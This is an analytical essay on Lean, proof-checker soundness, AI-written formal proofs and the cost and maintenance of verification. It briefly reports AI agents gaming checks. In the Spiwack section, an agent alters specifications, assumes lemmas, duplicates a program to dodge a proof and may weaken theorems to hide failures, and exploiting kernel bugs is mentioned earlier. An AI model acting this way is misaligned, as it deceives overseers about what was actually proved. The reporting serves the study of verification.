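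An independent second checker helps only if someone can run it, and few people can repeat such checks on their own computers. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory while compiling it. According to Xena, he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. De Moura concedes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines.

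Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem unless someone asked it to, in what he calls publicity stunts. But he works on Lean, and he would not know about an exploit that fooled everyone. Still, the risk looks small at present for an ordinary user with current checkers. It is larger for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers and relies on the official kernel alone.

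### Does Lean put too much in its kernel?

In a July post about the Collatz incident, Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, disputes de Moura's case for independent checkers. He objects mainly to the design of Lean's kernel, which does work that other systems do outside their kernels.

Lists are a simple example. In Lean, a user declares that a list is either empty or an item followed by another list, and the kernel then generates the rules for reasoning about lists, such as induction. If the code that generates the rules has a mistake, a false rule can become part of the logic. Isabelle has code outside the kernel that constructs such types from more basic mathematics and proves the same rules as theorems. A mistake in that code makes the proof fail but doesn't add a false rule to the logic. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulating what one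 wants to theft, and of deriving it to "honest toil".

The 2026 bugs fit this criticism fairly well. The July bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types. The August release added a check on the reasoning rules that the kernel generates for each new type. The kernel had previously installed these rules without rechecking them. The Lean FRO is also simplifying the kernel's logic to make checkers easier to write. But a smaller logic alone would not have prevented the faults in the runtime or the number library. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs. He recommends that people who care most about soundness use HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

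Paulson also thinks that storing proofs for later checking is wasteful. In a design that Robin Milner developed about fifty years ago, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules of inference can create a theorem, so there is no need to keep the proof. Paulson compares stored proofs to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. For de Moura, one of the main advantages of stored proofs is that the kernel can check them in its own process, away from the untrusted code that produced them. De Moura has the better argument for AI-written proofs. The recipient may have good reason not to trust that code, and nanoda could reject the two false proofs that exploited the equality bug only because it had stored proofs to examine.

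*Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* (de Moura) argues for a richer logic because being able to formalize something in principle is very different from being able to do it in practice. Lean has dependent types, which can mention values, so that "a list of length *n*" is a type. De Moura says that these make abstract algebra and modern geometry practical to formalize without long encodings. Lean's kernel can also confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by computing the sum, where a more basic system might need a chain of explicit steps. The resulting proofs are shorter, and the statements are easier to read.

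Readability affects safety too, since misstated theorems have so far been far more common than kernel bugs. A richer logic could increase the risk of a kernel bug and still, by making statements easier to read, reduce the overall risk of relying on a false or irrelevant result. This is a plausible defence of Lean's design, but de Moura offers no measurements to support it. To test it, someone would have to compare how often readers miss errors in Lean statements and in equivalent statements in Isabelle or HOL Light.

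### Many checkers, one proof assistant

All the checkers in the Arena apply Lean's rules to proofs built on the same definitions. If Mathlib defined a concept wrongly, every checker would accept the resulting theorems, and would be correct to do so under those rules. A second proof assistant with its own library helps protect against this kind of error in a way that another Lean checker can't.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, advises mathematicians to use more than one proof assistant, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026). She was discussing Lean in general, not de Moura's essays. She worries less about bugs than about how definitions are chosen for Lean's library. A group of Lean users makes these choices, and although she finds the process largely democratic, the group has to settle on one answer even when several are reasonable.

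The definitions chosen so far suit number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory and category theory. The article compares this with Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who began rewriting the subject in a uniform, abstract style in the 1930s. Their work made algebraic geometry more reliable, but combinatorics and graph theory, which fitted the style badly, were marginal at many leading universities for decades. Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University thinks Lean could likewise nudge people towards ideas that are easy to formalize. She says she has found many cases in which a system's behaviour drew attention away from the mathematics, but the article doesn't describe them. So far, the danger is more a reasonable inference from history than a measured effect in Lean.

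Lean's dominance is easier to document. Hales calls it the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says no other has ever been as widely embraced. Slides from Lean's developers (2026) reported more than 250,000 installations in June. Google DeepMind, Harmonic and ByteDance achieved medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems built on Lean, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used it for their largest formal proofs.

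De Moura cites the three Olympiad systems as evidence for Lean's design, since independent teams all chose Lean. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a team might choose Lean for its library and training data even if another system had a somewhat better logic. By de Moura's own account, a large library gives AI better training data, which leads to better proofs, a more useful library and more users.

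But the same process is also the best argument for concentrating on one proof assistant. Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, and a new proof can cite any of them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University compares this to building a spaceship from off-the-shelf parts, without every engineer needing to know how to mine the ore. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. If they split their work among five proof assistants, they would lose much of this, because a theorem proved in one can't simply be cited in another.

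De Moura also argues that AI makes the choice of proof assistant more important, because people still have to read statements and guide the work, while the AI benefits from good automation and clear error messages. There is some evidence against this. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported that AI had formalized large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks, producing 130,000 lines in a proof assistant based on set theory. Urban expected AI formalization to become easy in any proof assistant. De Moura calls formalizing a chapter of topology impressive but says the real test is a library of hundreds of thousands of theorems that people can maintain. Mathlib has passed that test. Urban's result shows that AI can write a great deal of formal mathematics in another system, but not that the result could be maintained at Mathlib's size.

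Lean's open-source licence protects users from some of the dangers of relying on one tool. If the Lean FRO closed or made bad decisions, others could continue developing the software, and anyone can write a new checker today. The licence does not reduce the dependence on definitions that thousands of later proofs already use. De Moura would count it as a success if something better replaced Lean, and he expects today's libraries and design lessons to help people build the replacement.

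In March, Riehl doubted that using several proof assistants would be practical, because formalization takes so much work. That doubt has less force now that Anthropic's system has produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It is no longer unrealistic to ask for the most important theorems to be proved in two systems. But the second proof would be a real check on the definitions only if someone wrote its statement from the original mathematics. If an AI only translated the Lean version, it could copy any mistakes.

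## Is formalization affordable, and do proofs survive change?

For decades the most practical objection to formal proof was that hardly anyone could afford it. When Thomas Hales set out to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2003, he expected it to take about 20 years of work. The best-known example in software is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and about 435 lines of verified C per person per year.

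De Moura agrees that cost was always the obstacle. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* he replies that AI "changes the economics", citing a mathematician who used an AI agent to formalize the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. An earlier formalization had taken dozens of people more than a year. He also expects AI to make verified software as easy to produce as unverified software. The results of 2026 strongly support the claim that proofs have become much cheaper, but they don't yet support his expectation about verified software.

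### How far the price has fallen

Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant, running to September 2029, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. His project did not plan a complete proof by then, and for now it assumes deep results from the 1980s. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents produced a complete proof in 11 days. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the agents what to do first. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful run used a platform that records which statements depend on which others, so that many agents can work separately.

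The agents wrote about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), or roughly 200,000 for each of the 29,500 theorems in the final proof. Anthropic doesn't give a price. But in a smaller experiment, its researchers used three personal subscriptions for three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

The agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in full, but they proved the famous theorems it depends on only in the special cases they needed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, which accompanies the proof, says the project's documentation warns against citing any of these special cases as a formalization of the general theorem. A mathematician who needs the general version of Ribet's theorem, for instance, still has to wait for someone to formalize it.

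In software, the most carefully described project concerns Move, a language for programs that manage money on blockchains. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that might follow a reference to data that is no longer there. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes a new checker and a Lean proof that the programs it accepts are free of such errors. Ilya Sergey, a co-author, finished the 39,000 lines of Lean with Claude in 27 working days.

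The time this saved can only be guessed, because nobody did the work without AI. In their slides, Lean's developers estimate that it would have taken five to six months, which would mean AI made it four or five times faster. The paper mentions a person-year, which would mean eight or nine times faster. Sergey is an expert in this kind of proof, so a beginner might save much less.

The Move proof covers a Lean model of the checker, not the production code. The model omits some features, including global storage, and the compiler's analysis of which references are live at each point. The researchers compared the model with the production checker on 156 programs from Move's test suite, and the two gave the same verdicts.

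The October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, comes closest to the everyday software that de Moura wants verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are in Rocq (formerly Coq) rather than Lean and run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

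The project automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal statements that the program never crashes, whatever the input, so nobody had to write 123 specifications by hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

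A library could satisfy a theorem that it never crashes and still return the wrong answer every time. Claude proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format. That standard already existed, just as Fermat's theorem already had a one-line statement. So the most dramatic savings come from projects in which people had to do almost no work to get the specification.

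### A small program with a demanding specification

In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tried a case where the specification had to be written. Arnaud Spiwack, the former head of research at the software consultancy Tweag, has a PhD and long experience with Rocq, which he used instead of Lean. He tested almost exactly the division of labour that de Moura recommends, though he was not replying to de Moura. He wrote the specifications and a few types, and an AI agent wrote the rest of the code and all the proofs.

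He chose a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For "*p* and not *q*" the answer is yes, because the formula is true when *p* is true and *q* is false. This is a favourable test because the solver's main requirement is short and clear.

The work went considerably faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand. But Spiwack thinks he would have finished sooner by writing the program without proofs. The proof needed an invariant about 50 lines long, a condition that stays true at every step of the solver's work. He left parts of the invariant out, and the agent spent a long time trying to prove something that didn't hold. The parser and command-line interface had no real specification.

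Some of this effort may be avoidable. An invariant is only a step in the proof, so a wrong one makes the proof fail, and users don't have to read it. In the Move project, Claude proposed most of the 35 clauses of a similar invariant, and Sergey accepted, reworded or rejected them. An agent that found the invariant for Spiwack would have saved him much of the trouble.

His other complaint is harder to answer. Even a complete description of a program's output doesn't determine how the program computes it, so he still had to check the generated code for slow or badly chosen methods. The agent also changed specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them, and once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. Lean's comparator would catch a changed theorem or a forbidden axiom, but not a slow algorithm.

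The proofs were also expensive to generate. Spiwack regularly used up a week's allowance of tokens in under two days, and guesses that the proofs took about a hundred times as many tokens as the program. At that ratio, even if AI became 90% cheaper, the proofs would still cost ten times what the program costs today. He calls this a single small experiment, and it can't show what would happen in larger projects. But it is evidence against de Moura's hope that verified code will be as easy to produce as unverified code, because even an expert working on a simple, well-understood problem found it harder.

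De Moura's own experiment went better. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how ten Claude agents built a small programming language called Radix in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines. Five of the theorems show that optimizations preserve what a program does. De Moura wrote none of the code, so the agents also wrote the 16 rules that define what a Radix program does. Anyone who wants to rely on the theorems has to read those rules. De Moura accepts this and predicts that AI will write Lean while humans "read and audit" it.

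### What happens when something changes

Critics have long worried that proofs can't be kept up to date as software changes. For example, de Moura's slides prove that 3 is odd by supplying *k* = 1 in *n* = 2*k* + 1. Suppose a library's maintainers redefine "odd" to mean that *n* leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. The number 3 is still odd, but Lean rejects the old proof because it supplies a *k* that the new definition doesn't use. Once someone repairs that proof, other proofs that only cite the theorem "3 is odd" work without changes, but any that used the old definition directly need their own repairs.

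A change to a program has a similar effect. If an engineer replaces a simple loop with a faster one, the theorem is now about the new loop, and a proof that followed the old loop step by step no longer works. An update to Lean can break a proof even when nobody changes the program or its definitions. A tactic may simplify a goal differently, and the next command, which was written for the old result, then fails.

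In the Fermat proof, agents had added generated code (31% of the files by size) that switches off library rules to keep each proof's surroundings fixed. Even so, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the 29,511 proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. These figures come from Claude's own assessment about two weeks after the run, so the repairs probably took days or weeks rather than years.

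Lean reports an error for all of these failures, so nobody can mistake a broken proof for a working one. A project can avoid them by staying on an old version of Lean, but it then keeps that version's bugs, including any in the kernel.

A guarantee can also stop being useful while its proof remains valid. Suppose a company proves that only people in its staff database can open the payroll file. A year later it adds outside contractors to the database so that they can book meeting rooms. The program hasn't changed and Lean still accepts the proof, but the contractors can now read everyone's salary. No proof assistant can detect that the theorem no longer matches what the company wants.

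### Can AI do the repairs?

Repairing proofs after a change seems to be one of the things AI does best. Nowacki and colleagues report that Claude was most effective at carrying a change through a large set of proofs. When they added vectors (lists of values) to their model of Move, Claude updated more than 30 files in a day, because each needed much the same change. Adding types with several variants took five days, and a human had to design the representation after Claude's proposal did not work. So AI can make routine repairs quickly, but a change that undermines the idea behind a proof can still need an expert.

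Spiwack was impressed by repair too, despite his other doubts. An agent that sees a proof fail will often add a missing lemma in another file, which people find tedious and older automation couldn't do. But he warns that agents do change important statements, which are easy to overlook among hundreds of lines of updated proofs. An agent can make the errors disappear by weakening the theorem, which hides the failure. He recommends keeping the important statements in a separate place, where any change is easy to see.

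### Is Lean less brittle than automatic solvers?

De Moura thinks the choice of tool matters. Some verification tools hand each proof to an automatic solver, which searches for an answer and may report only success or failure. He argues that such proofs often break when the solver is updated, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. The solver guesses which facts to try first, and a small change can lead it into a long, fruitless search that runs out of time. De Moura knows the problem well because he created Z3, one of the most widely used solvers. According to slides from Lean's developers, this brittleness in verifying whole programs was part of the background to his starting Lean in 2013.

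Lean only partly avoids the problem. A checker can examine a finished proof object without repeating the search, but people and AI agents normally store tactics, which Lean runs again whenever it compiles the file. Some tactics also search, including `grind`, which de Moura helped write and which borrows ideas from modern solvers, although the kernel checks the proof it produces. In the Fermat proof, about 11,700 files set their own limits on computation, some as high as 2,000 times Lean's default. A proof that needs so much searching could easily fail after a small change to Lean, much as a solver's proof would.

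Lean has a clearer advantage after a proof fails, because it shows which goal remains and which facts are available, so a person or an AI has somewhere to start. But AI can also repair solver-based proofs. Spiwack cites Nik Swamy's account of using AI to move an entire verified garbage collector between versions of F\*, a language that relies on Z3. The work was still laborious, but much less so than doing it by hand. Neither de Moura nor his critics directly compare how often Lean proofs and solver-based proofs break under the same changes.

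### What people still pay for

Very long proofs also take a lot of computing time to check. A clean build of the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine like the one Anthropic lent Buzzard, and could take up to three days on an eight-core laptop with enough memory. Lean's developers acknowledge that, with Lean's standard tools, the time to verify a program grows faster than the program's length. They have built a new framework that removes this problem in a test with up to 1,000 repeated steps, and they say verifying something as large as the Signal messaging software would be too slow without it.

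The Fermat proof is also hard to learn from. Anthropic published it without comments because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. About a fifth of its proof lines are exact copies of others, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. If an update breaks that lemma, someone has to fix every copy. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the formalization, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But he told Anthropic that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough for others to build on. The best parts could still enter Mathlib if people rewrote them in general form. However, Mathlib already has more than 2,600 proposed changes awaiting attention, and it requires contributors to understand whatever an AI writes for them.

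The old objection that proofs take too much skilled labour is therefore out of date for many problems. Alperen Keles, who argued for testing alongside proof in 2025, agrees in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles 2026) that AI has made formal verification mainstream, though he still doubts that the label "formally verified" is informative enough. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their company sells this kind of work, but the Move and Tweag projects support the same conclusion. The human time a proof takes now depends much less on its length than on how many requirements people have to state and review, and how often those requirements change.
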